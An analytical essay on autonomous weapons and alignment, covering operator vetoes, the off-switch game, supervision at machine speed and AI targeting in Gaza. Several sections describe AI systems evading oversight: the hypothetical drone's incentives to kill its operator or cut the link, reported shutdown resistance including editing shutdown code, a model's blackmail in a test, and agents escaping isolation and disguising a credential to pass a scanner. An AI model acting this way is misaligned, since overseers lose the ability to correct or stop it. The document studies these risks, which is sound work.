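In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues use the term "predictability problem" for people's limited certainty about what an AI system will do after deployment. The problem covers far more than wrong goals. Their list of hazards includes malfunctions, badly specified rewards, tampering with training data, the type of warhead, and how long a weapon operates far from its controllers. They judge risk by how likely and severe the harm is, so for their purposes it matters little whether a wrong goal or a faulty sensor caused it.

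The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Blanchard and colleagues point out that predictability is a matter of degree, so somebody would have to decide how much is sufficient. Blanchard and colleagues would also consider what the weapon can do, since its hardware limits its possible actions. A highly unpredictable weapon that could do almost no damage might be acceptable.

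Weapons that keep learning in the field would be particularly hard to predict. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, distinguishes the difficulty of predicting how such a weapon will respond to something new from that of explaining its decision afterwards. Hua nevertheless argues that human control may be unnecessary, or even harmful, if the weapon would obey the law better without it. Hua endorses Alan Schuller's test, under which a weapon needs no further human control once in use if its compliance with the law is reasonably predictable. Hua would also require programmers to make compliance as predictable as they can, and suggests that future weapons might have the objective of minimising civilian harm.

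That would be a good objective, but CoinRun shows that a system trained on the right objective may not learn it. Continued learning also undermines the evidence for Schuller's test, because 3,000 clean trials last month are evidence about last month's version of the weapon. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the software before deployment, but the weapon then can't adapt to a changing battlefield, which was the reason for letting it learn.

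In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, Wood argues that a weapon can be called reliable only for a particular use by a particular user. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a laboratory, but a trained marine who keeps clearing out the sand may still get good results from it. A dog's owner can often predict what it will do when a stranger can't. Wood also discusses the anti-radiation missile, which generally locks on to the strongest radio source in front of it and cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it where there are both and it hits the civilian one, Wood holds that the missile behaved predictably and the user was negligent.

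The Patriot's record fits this view well. The Defense Science Board found that the system's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The same battery and crew might have been reliable in a war with heavy missile attacks.

But Wood's argument depends on users knowing what their weapon can't do. The crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, yet their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. When a weapon has learned the wrong goal, experience with it may even mislead its users. Someone who had watched the CoinRun agent finish 10,000 levels would have been very confident that it would go for the coin.

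### When two systems meet

A commander who understands his own weapon thoroughly may still be unable to predict what it will do when it meets the enemy's. In a harmless example from 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking enormous sums for the textbook *The Making of a Fly*. One seller repeatedly set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its own at about 0.998 times the first's. Each round of adjustments raised both prices by roughly 27 per cent, and the higher one passed $23 million. Neither rule would have caused this against a competitor with a fixed price.

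Armed patrol boats from two hostile navies could get into a similar loop. If one navy's boats answer each burst of fire with $a$ times as many rounds, and the other's with $b$ times as many, every full exchange multiplies the firing by $ab$. The shooting dies down if $ab$ is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1. Suppose one admiral sets $a$ at 0.8, so that his boats fire fewer rounds than they receive. If the enemy has set $b$ at 1.5, then $ab = 1.2$, and after ten exchanges the firing has increased about sixfold. The admiral can't learn $b$ by testing his own boats, and the enemy has good reason to keep it secret.

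Real engagements would be less regular than this, and there is little evidence about how often they would escalate. The RAND Corporation's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A single game with human players can show how such escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

### Which failures are failures of alignment

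Almost all of these failures count as misalignment in the broad sense, but far fewer involve the mismatched goal that the strict sense requires.

| Failure | Broad sense | Strict sense |
|---|---|---|
| A Patriot computer classifies a Tornado as a missile | Yes | No, although people had written the criteria for a missile too broadly |
| A mistaken command switches on a drone boat's software in harbour | Yes | Not the command itself, but arguably the distance rule, if it made no exception for a towboat |
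| A weapon with a 95 per cent accurate classifier attacks mostly civilians | Yes, if the army meant to spare them | No |
| A drone attacks an ambulance because it has learned to attack the third vehicle | Yes | Yes |
| Two navies' boats escalate a skirmish that neither navy wanted | Yes | Not if each boat follows the goal its own navy intended |

The critics are mostly right about the documented accidents. The only clear case in the strict column is hypothetical, and better IFF equipment would have done more for the Tornado's crew than any research on goals. But people had programmed the Patriot's criteria, and the drone boat was apparently following a fixed distance rule, so neither accident is much evidence about weapons that learn what to attack. If such a weapon started hitting ambulances, its army might well record the cause as poor target recognition, and its engineers might be unable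 to show otherwise.

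## Whether a weapon would resist its operator's veto

A weapon with a wrong goal does less harm if a person can veto each strike. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a drone that had defeated this safeguard in simulation. Law and the Future of War quotes him as saying that the Air Force was training the drone to find surface-to-air missiles and gave it points for destroying them. Sometimes the operator told the drone not to fire, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes him as saying that the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and that the drone began destroying the tower that carried the operator's orders.

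The simulation never took place. An Air Force spokesperson told reporters that the service had run no such simulation, according to Task & Purpose. PolitiFact reports that on 2 June the Society published a correction in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The longer text in UAS Vision's *USAF Official ‘Misspoke’ About AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test* adds that the Air Force has not tested any armed AI in this way. But Hamilton stood by the point of the story, saying "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to".

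A thought experiment can show by arithmetic alone that a scoring rule rewards an attack on the operator, but it can't show that a real weapon would find the attack and carry it out. The Society's original summary, which Willison (2023) preserved, blurred this distinction by describing an AI that decided vetoes were interfering with its "higher mission".

### The drone's arithmetic

Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and its operator vetoes 30 per cent of its strikes. Each site it finds is then worth 7 points on average under supervision and 10 points without it. Removing the veto would gain the drone an average of three points per site, so it has an incentive to do so even if it has no wish to survive and no hostility to the operator.

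A penalty for killing the operator deters the drone only if it exceeds the points the drone would gain by doing so. If the penalty is 50 points and the mission has ten expected sites, killing the operator gains 30 points and loses 50. With 20 expected sites, it gains 60, for a net gain of 10. The engineers could make the penalty so large that no mission could outweigh it, but the drone could still gain three points per site by cutting the link, without incurring the penalty. If they also penalised attacks on the tower, the drone could fly behind a hill that blocks the signal.

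The designers could give the drone the same 10 points for a vetoed strike as for one it carries out, instead of adding penalties. It would then gain nothing by escaping the veto. But if they set the reward for vetoed strikes slightly too high, the drone would score best by proposing strikes that the operator is sure to refuse, such as strikes on hospitals. Even at exactly 10 points, it would have no reason to keep the link to the operator working.

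Nate Soares and colleagues asked for more than this in 2015, when they defined a corrigible AI system. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four conditions. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. A drone that is indifferent to vetoes might meet the first condition, but it fails the third because it would fly behind the hill as readily as anywhere else.

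A better rule would give points only for strikes that the operator has approved. The drone would then gain no points by cutting the link. It could still raise its score by getting more approvals, for example by sending the operator the pictures in which a doubtful target looks most like a missile site. Soares and colleagues wanted to rule out this kind of manipulation.

A drone would gain from destroying its communications tower only if it is allowed to fire when it hears nothing from its operator. That is the case when a human is on the loop, whereas a drone with a human in the loop holds fire until the human approves. Armies have a strong reason to let drones fire without contact, because an enemy with a jammer can disarm any drone that holds fire whenever it loses its link.

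### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth some amount $U$ to a human. $U$ may be negative, and the robot doesn't know it exactly. The robot has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields $U$.
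2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. It can announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets it proceed or switches it off.

A human who knows $U$ and chooses sensibly will allow the action when $U$ is positive and stop it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of $U$ with every negative value replaced by zero:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0).$$

The right-hand side is the value of acting at once or of switching off, whichever is higher. The robot never loses by waiting for such a human to decide, and it gains whenever it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

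A drone detects what looks like a missile launcher. It assigns a 90 per cent chance to a launcher, a lawful target, and a 10 per cent chance to an ambulance. Striking a launcher is worth +10 and striking an ambulance is worth −40, so striking at once has an expected value of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 40 = 5$. Holding fire is worth 0. Requesting the operator's approval is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, because the operator approves a strike on the launcher and forbids one on the ambulance.

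This drone has a reason to accept a veto because the veto contains information about the target. In Hamilton's story, the drone's score goes up by 10 whatever it hits, so a veto tells it nothing about the value of the strike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that if the robot treats the human's decision as a random event, waiting for approval is never better than the best of the other two options, acting at once or switching itself off. With a 70 per cent chance of approval, waiting is worth an average of 7 points, the same as Hamilton's drone earned under supervision.

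The robot in the game aims for whatever the human values and is uncertain what that is, whereas Hamilton's drone aims for a fixed score that is only a proxy for what the human values. Both differences depend on how people design the machine's goal. On this analysis, making a learning weapon accept a veto is an alignment problem in the strict sense, because better sensors and a stronger radio would not change what the drone gains by escaping supervision.

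But the result depends on a very good operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which would be wrong to defer to its passenger. Suppose the drone's operator makes the wrong decision in a fraction $e$ of cases, whatever the target is. Asking is then worth

$$9(1-e) - 4e = 9 - 13e,$$

which falls below 5 once the operator is wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time.

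An overconfident drone would defer to its operator only if the operator made far fewer mistakes. If its classifier put the chance of an ambulance at 1 per cent, the drone would calculate the value of striking at once as 9.5 and of asking first as 9.9. By that calculation, an operator who was wrong more than about 4 per cent of the time would be worse than no operator. A badly calibrated classifier would therefore give the drone a reason to bypass its operator even if it had the right goal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

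The original game also assumes that the drone loses nothing by waiting, which is seldom true in combat. If half the lawful targets escape while the operator decides, asking is worth 4.5, and the drone does better by striking at once. The incentive to ask disappears when more than about 44 per cent escape. Smaller problems can combine to have the same effect. An operator who is wrong a fifth of the time reduces the value of asking to 6.4, and a delay in which a fifth of the lawful targets escape reduces it to 7.2. Together they reduce it to 4.96, slightly less than the value of striking at once.

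Designers can't solve this by making the drone doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies produces less value for the human, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more possible actions. Their game also doesn't include an enemy. An enemy who could imitate the operator's signal could veto every strike, and the more a drone allowed for that possibility, the less it would learn from a genuine veto.

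### What resistance requires

A weapon may be unable to cut the link to its operator even if doing so would serve its objective. It needs three things to do what Hamilton described.

- A model of the operator. Something in the software has to represent the operator, or at least the link, as a cause of lost points.
- Planning over time. Destroying a tower earns nothing by itself and pays only when a later strike goes ahead.
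- Actions that affect the link. The weapon must be able to hit the tower, fly out of range or change its own settings.

Training can sometimes substitute for the first two. A drone without a planner might hit the tower by accident in simulation, score more for the rest of the mission, and so develop a habit of hitting towers. But this could happen only if the engineers had put a tower and a vetoing operator into the simulation, not just missile sites.

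None of the existing weapons described earlier is known to meet these conditions. A landmine meets none of them. The Harpy needs no contact with an operator, and the drone that hit the wall in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no antenna, so neither had a veto to resist. A Phalanx crew member can stop the gun, but the gun's software can track incoming missiles without representing the crew. A drone that follows a marked target through jamming keeps going because its makers programmed it to, and it did nothing to cause the jamming. Armies keep the details of newer systems secret, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that those systems don't meet the conditions.

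Rebecca Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) asks readers to imagine armed AI agents escaping the constraints that armies place on them, and argues that this is already happening in Ukraine. Her example is the Zaporizhzhia drone, which by all accounts went where its operators sent it, though they apparently could not recall it. Being unable to recall a drone may be a good reason to ban such weapons, but it is not the same as the drone escaping control.

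Many AI researchers expect more capable systems to resist shutdown even if nobody programs them to, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Stuart Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Thorstad replies that a system may have many goals, and that respect for what people want could be one of them. He compares such a system to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. His reply applies less well to a weapon whose only goal is a score for destroyed targets, because nothing else in the score could outweigh the points for destroying a target. For now, the weapon is too simple to resist a veto, but that protection would weaken as its makers improved it.

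Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give a mathematical argument, which Thorstad also examines, about situations that a system never met in training. They assume that the system is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have scored best in training. For each such goal that favours shutting down in a new situation, there is another, equally likely, that favours carrying on, provided the system gives enough weight to the distant future. This second goal swaps the value of being shut down with the value of a state to which the system can keep returning. If there are nine such states, the chance that the system favours shutdown is at most one in ten.

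Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats will also not steal an albino snake, even if they have never come across an unattended one, and he argues that leading AI models generalise in a similar way. But those models have learned from a very wide range of material, including much about people and their orders. A drone that had learned only from simulated missile sites would have much less to generalise from when it received its first veto. His reply is therefore more reassuring about general systems than about narrow ones, even though only general systems could plan a way round the veto.

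### Shutdown experiments

Researchers have tested whether language models, which have some of these abilities, resist being shut down. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, the models learned that the next request would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

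Instructions to comply greatly reduced resistance, though the effect varied by model. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a stricter measure of compliance. The model counted as complying only if it immediately requested the next task, which triggered its shutdown. Saving its work first counted as a failure.

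| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over every other instruction, and it should keep requesting tasks | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 trials. The instructions in the last two rows also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, over 500 trials. When the shutdown order came only after the models had finished the maths, all three always complied.

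Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the maths and to allow shutdown, and that it was unclear which took priority. They call this a risk of accidents more than evidence of misalignment. Gemini's written reasoning supports this view. It often mentioned a need to finish the task or save progress, and in a third of the trials in which Gemini failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

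A critic who replied to the post accepts the figures but not the explanation. In his view, the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them reach their goal but gave more weight to explicit instructions. Developers can't write a special instruction for every harmful shortcut, and he expects such reasoning to become stronger as companies train models on longer tasks. Another participant answered that a model may reason "shutdown would stop this task" without any general tendency to preserve itself, and that this narrower reasoning is enough to explain the results.

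Hamilton's story requires only the narrower reasoning, because an ignored veto is the same problem for the operator whether the drone was protecting its existence or finishing its mission. The more useful finding is that clear instructions worked so well, since an army can decide in advance that a veto overrides the mission and train its weapons accordingly. But 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and it didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted most.

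In another test, as Thorstad recounts it, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This resembles the first half of Hamilton's story, except that the model blackmailed the supervisor rather than killing him. The situation was artificial, and the researchers who run such tests acknowledge that the tests are limited.

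The experiment closest to a weapon used a robot dog. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled the dog using its camera and was told to patrol a room. A large red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials, the model took steps to prevent the shutdown after the camera showed a person pressing the button. For example, it changed the code that carried out the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this resistance rarer but did not eliminate it in simulation.

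With only ten trials, a result of three in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But the experiment shows that a physical robot can meet all three conditions. The model could see the person and the button, connect the press with the end of its patrol, and edit the shutdown code. The people who set up the robot chose to allow the last of these. If the button had disconnected the battery instead, there would have been no code to change.

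### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, AI agents got around human restrictions outside experiments designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for long periods and tried out internally. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying. In one task, it had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task's own rules called for submitting them on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its closed environment to submit them there. In another task, it disguised a login credential to get it past an automatic scanner that had blocked it.

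The first case resembles the shutdown experiments, because the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. The second is closer to resisting a veto, because the scanner had in effect refused permission and the model stated in its reasoning that it was trying to get round the scanner. OpenAI paused the model's use, trained it further and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions and can halt the work. It then restored limited access. The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long tasks. A drone on a long mission might lose track of a restriction and violate it, which would be a reliability failure and need a different remedy.

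A more serious incident followed in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity tests, escaped their isolation and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

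One cause of the incident that bears directly on weapons is that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Such tasks made up 198 of the 898 in the test, but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents took greater risks the longer they worked. A drone ordered to destroy a launcher that has already left would also face a task it could not complete. The American directive would have it break off or ask for new input. Training that rewards only destroyed targets would instead push it to continue, because it gives no credit for a sensible decision to stop.

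Some of the agents did hesitate. OpenAI published reasoning in which one recognised that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised. Others waited for permission, but asked another agent for it. A tendency to defer is therefore no protection if the system defers to the wrong party. Armed drones that took instructions from one another could have the same weakness.

These agents evaded barriers and automatic checks, which is different from defying a person who has told them to stop. They were also much more capable than any guidance software known to be in a drone. But their behaviour makes Hamilton's story more plausible as a prediction about capable systems, because when given a task, they looked for ways round whatever kept them from a good score.

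### Building in the veto

With today's simpler weapons, engineers can enforce a veto without solving any alignment problem. They can put a separate circuit between the guidance software and the warhead that arms the warhead only when the operator sends a coded signal. A classifier that steers towards trucks can't search for a flaw in the circuit. But jamming the signal makes the weapon useless, so the army may prefer to let the warhead arm without a signal after the link has failed.

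For more capable systems, researchers have tried to remove the reason to resist. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. Their agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that delays the end of the game. For example, a game might last two moves, or five if the agent presses the button, with enough time to collect both coins only in the longer game. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. The specially trained agents chose between the two lengths at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up whatever it could have done with more time, and that this loss has no upper limit.

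A commander might accept that loss for a weapon he could always recall. But the method deals with shutdown, and Hamilton's operator was vetoing single strikes, which doesn't shorten the drone's mission. An agent trained this way would still choose the higher-scoring of two equally long missions, so it would still have a reason to destroy the tower to avoid vetoes.

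## Whether people can supervise decisions made at machine speed

A veto is only as good as the judgment of the person who holds it. An operator who supervises armed drones may judge badly because he has only a few seconds, a blurred picture or no working radio link. Researchers who study the oversight of advanced AI worry about a supervisor who has plenty of time and information but still can't tell whether the machine's answer is right. Both supervisors can end up approving things they haven't assessed, but more time and information would help only the first. The drone operator could probably tell a rifle from a spade if he had an hour and a second camera, whereas a manager who can't program could spend a week on software that an AI wrote and still have to trust it.

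### Twelve seconds per target

Suppose one operator supervises 100 drones and each drone proposes three targets an hour. He must review 300 proposals an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each if he never pauses. In that time he must find the target in the picture, decide whether it is lawful and look for bystanders.

In practice, his position is worse, because proposals don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and he spends 10 seconds on each, the standard formula for queues gives an average wait of 25 seconds before he starts to look at one, and the people in the picture may have moved by then. At 11 seconds each, the average wait is about a minute, and at 12 the queue grows without limit.

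Suppose the operator reviews only 200 of the 300 proposals. With a human in the loop, the other 100 lapse and the army loses some targets. With a human on the loop, the drones carry out those 100 attacks unreviewed. The first arrangement is safer, unless the operator starts approving everything to clear the queue, which makes him no better a safeguard than the man in Article 36's example who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on.

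He could instead review a random tenth of the proposals and let the rest go ahead. He would then have 30 to review an hour, with two minutes for each. If six of the 300 are wrong, his sample will contain 0.6 of them on average, so he will stop about one wrong attack every 100 minutes, while more than five an hour go ahead. In slightly more than half of all hours, he will see no mistakes.

Sampling works well for invoices because an auditor wants to know how many are wrong and the company can usually get its money back. After ten hours the operator would have reviewed 300 proposals and found about six mistakes, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. By then the drones would have made about 54 wrong attacks. The drones are autonomous weapons by the usual definition when they act on the nine-tenths of proposals he never sees, and he is only measuring how well they work.

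He would do better to review the proposals most likely to be wrong. The software's confidence scores help him find them only if the scores are low when the software is wrong. A drone that had learned to attack the third vehicle in a column might propose attacking an ambulance with high confidence. The army could also hire more operators, but if each proposal needs three minutes, 100 drones need 15 operators, which would undo much of the reduction in staff.

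### How people treat a machine's advice

A person who has enough time to check a system's output may still not check it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, and the training of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado encouraged it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can also cause deaths. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

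Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft to decide from its wing and tail shape whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

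People who knew the least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A short course on AI might therefore make operators more likely to defer to it than no course would. But switching can also correct a wrong answer, so these figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

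In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are low partly because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

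Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. They say the AI contradicted the participant in these trials. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is roughly the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI can't have contradicted them every time. The figure probably includes many trials in which cadets already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

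Military training may explain why the cadets were harder to mislead. But the cadets scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, while the civilians scored only 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this problem but does not remove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and no cadet had to approve targets for hours or live with the consequences.

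An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving the software may therefore make its supervisor worse at catching its mistakes. If the drones' error rate fell to one in 1,000 proposals, the operator would work for more than three hours on average before encountering a mistake, and by then he might well have stopped looking for one.

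### Target lists in Gaza

Software that recommends targets is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, because a person still has to order the attack. The American Maven system is one example. According to Kahn and colleagues, it let about 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, and in the 2026 war against Iran it reportedly brought information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

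The most disputed examples are two Israeli programs. The Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender scores people in Gaza for suspected membership of an armed group. Officers reportedly choose the score above which someone can become a target (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its partner Local Call in 2024. One of them, quoted in Longreads (2024), said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. That check can catch a mistake only when Lavender has picked a woman, because a male civilian would also pass it. Fortune (2024) adds that the list reportedly reached 37,000 people and that the sources put the program's accuracy at 90 per cent, but it could not verify these anonymous accounts.

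The Israeli military denies this. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Human Rights Watch has evidence against the first part of the denial. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the organisation believes is either Lavender or a program with the same underlying technology. The second part may describe the directives accurately, but officers can skip a check that a directive requires.

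The Washington Post later reported that vetting a target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Its sources said that at the start of the war the army reduced the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people with no confirmation, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male. Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's article when they say that the report of decisions in seconds was probably wrong. The article only partly supports them, because three minutes is much longer than 20 seconds, but checking a target's sex could take less than 20 seconds. Both accounts could be true of different units or different weeks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

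An Israeli intelligence officer quoted in The Conversation said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". That depends on how fast the army wants to strike. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At five hours per name, the roughly 300 soldiers in what the Post calls the target factory would each need about 617 hours, or 15 ordinary working weeks, if they did nothing else. The army could have reviewed the whole list carefully over several months, but not as fast as it wanted to bomb. A former chief of staff told an interviewer that analysts used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day.

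An analyst could open the information behind a prediction, but the reports sent to senior commanders omitted whether a target came from an algorithm or a human source. Even with more time, a commander wouldn't have known which targets to doubt. An extra column listing each target's source would have given him that information.

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that the debate on autonomous weapons should cover systems like these, because selecting the options already settles much of the decision. That is a good reason to regulate them, but they still differ from autonomous weapons in how people can supervise them. A commander can order people to slow down if they are approving a list too quickly, but can't give that order to a drone that is already out of contact.

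### What jamming does to supervision

A drone's receiver must pick out the operator's commands from everything else on the same radio frequencies, and a jammer fills those frequencies with noise. In open air, the power of a signal falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the noise reaches the drone 100 times as strong as the commands. The drone usually comes closest to enemy jammers at the end of its flight, when the operator's veto matters most.

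Before launch, someone has to decide what the drone will do if it loses the link. It can turn back, continue towards a target that a person has already marked, or look for a target itself. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives a reason for turning back. A drone may normally combine its own recognition of a target with an operator's judgment and other intelligence. With only its camera, it may not have enough evidence to justify an attack.

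But an army whose drones turn back when they lose their link will complete fewer attacks. If jammers cut the link on 60 of every 100 flights, it can complete at most 40 attacks, and the enemy can reduce that number by buying more jammers. An army that lets its drones carry on might complete nearly all 100. If it limits them to targets that a person has marked, people still choose the target but can't cancel the attack once the link is cut. If it lets the drones search for targets, people lose control over the choice of target as well.

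Commanders make this choice under severe pressure, but they have alternatives. Both armies in Ukraine also steer drones through long optical fibres, which radio jamming can't affect, although the fibre limits the drone's range and may snag. Unlike Hamilton's imaginary drone, a real drone that attacks after losing its link did nothing to escape supervision. The enemy cut the link, and the drone's own side had decided it should attack anyway. Better alignment wouldn't restore the operator's veto, because the drone is doing what its commanders chose.

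Machine speed can also protect people. Devitt imagines a missile launched at a building that a child then walks into, and asks whether it would be right for the missile to abort by itself. An army could let software cancel attacks without permission but never start them. It would then fail to hit some targets, including any that an enemy protected by faking the presence of civilians.

### Overseers who cannot judge the answer

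Alignment researchers expect AI systems to produce work that their overseers can't evaluate, such as a million-line program or a plan whose effects take years to appear. Research on this problem is often called "scalable oversight", and many of its proposals use AI to help people judge AI.

One proposal is to have a second AI criticise the first one's work and direct a person to possible flaws. Suppose a critic program picks out 30 of the 300 proposals the drone operator receives each hour, and those 30 include 80 per cent of the wrong ones. He would again have two minutes for each, and he would see 4.8 of the six mistakes instead of 0.6, though about one wrong attack an hour would still go ahead without his seeing it. The benefit depends on that 80 per cent, and a critic trained on the same pictures as the drones would probably make the same mistakes. The operator might also come to trust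 the critic too much.

In a proposal called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Its proponents hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend. Other researchers propose dividing a hard question into parts that a person can check, such as whether a vehicle is armoured and whether anybody is standing within 50 metres of it. Both methods might help an officer who has an afternoon to review a target list, but neither can be completed in 12 seconds. Debate also cannot establish whether a family is at home if there is no sensor data from inside the house.

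Researchers also study whether a capable system can learn from a less capable supervisor without copying the supervisor's mistakes, and whether they can read a system's aims from its internal workings, as they partly did in the maze experiment. Progress on either might give the operator a better drone, but it wouldn't help him supervise the drone, because this work takes place before launch.

An automatic monitor suits a jammed drone better than the other proposals do. It is a simple program that engineers can check thoroughly, and it stops the drone's more complicated program when that program breaks a limit. The monitor works at machine speed and needs no radio. But it can enforce only limits that people set in advance, such as the edge of a permitted area, so the operator contributes nothing after launch.

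### One problem or two

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that combining people with machines that work on a very different timescale might end in catastrophe. Schwarz applies this warning to AI-enabled weapons, arguing that their speed and opacity leave operators less and less room for moral judgment, even when a human formally makes the decision. Alignment researchers often cite the same article for its related warning that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure they gave it the right purpose.

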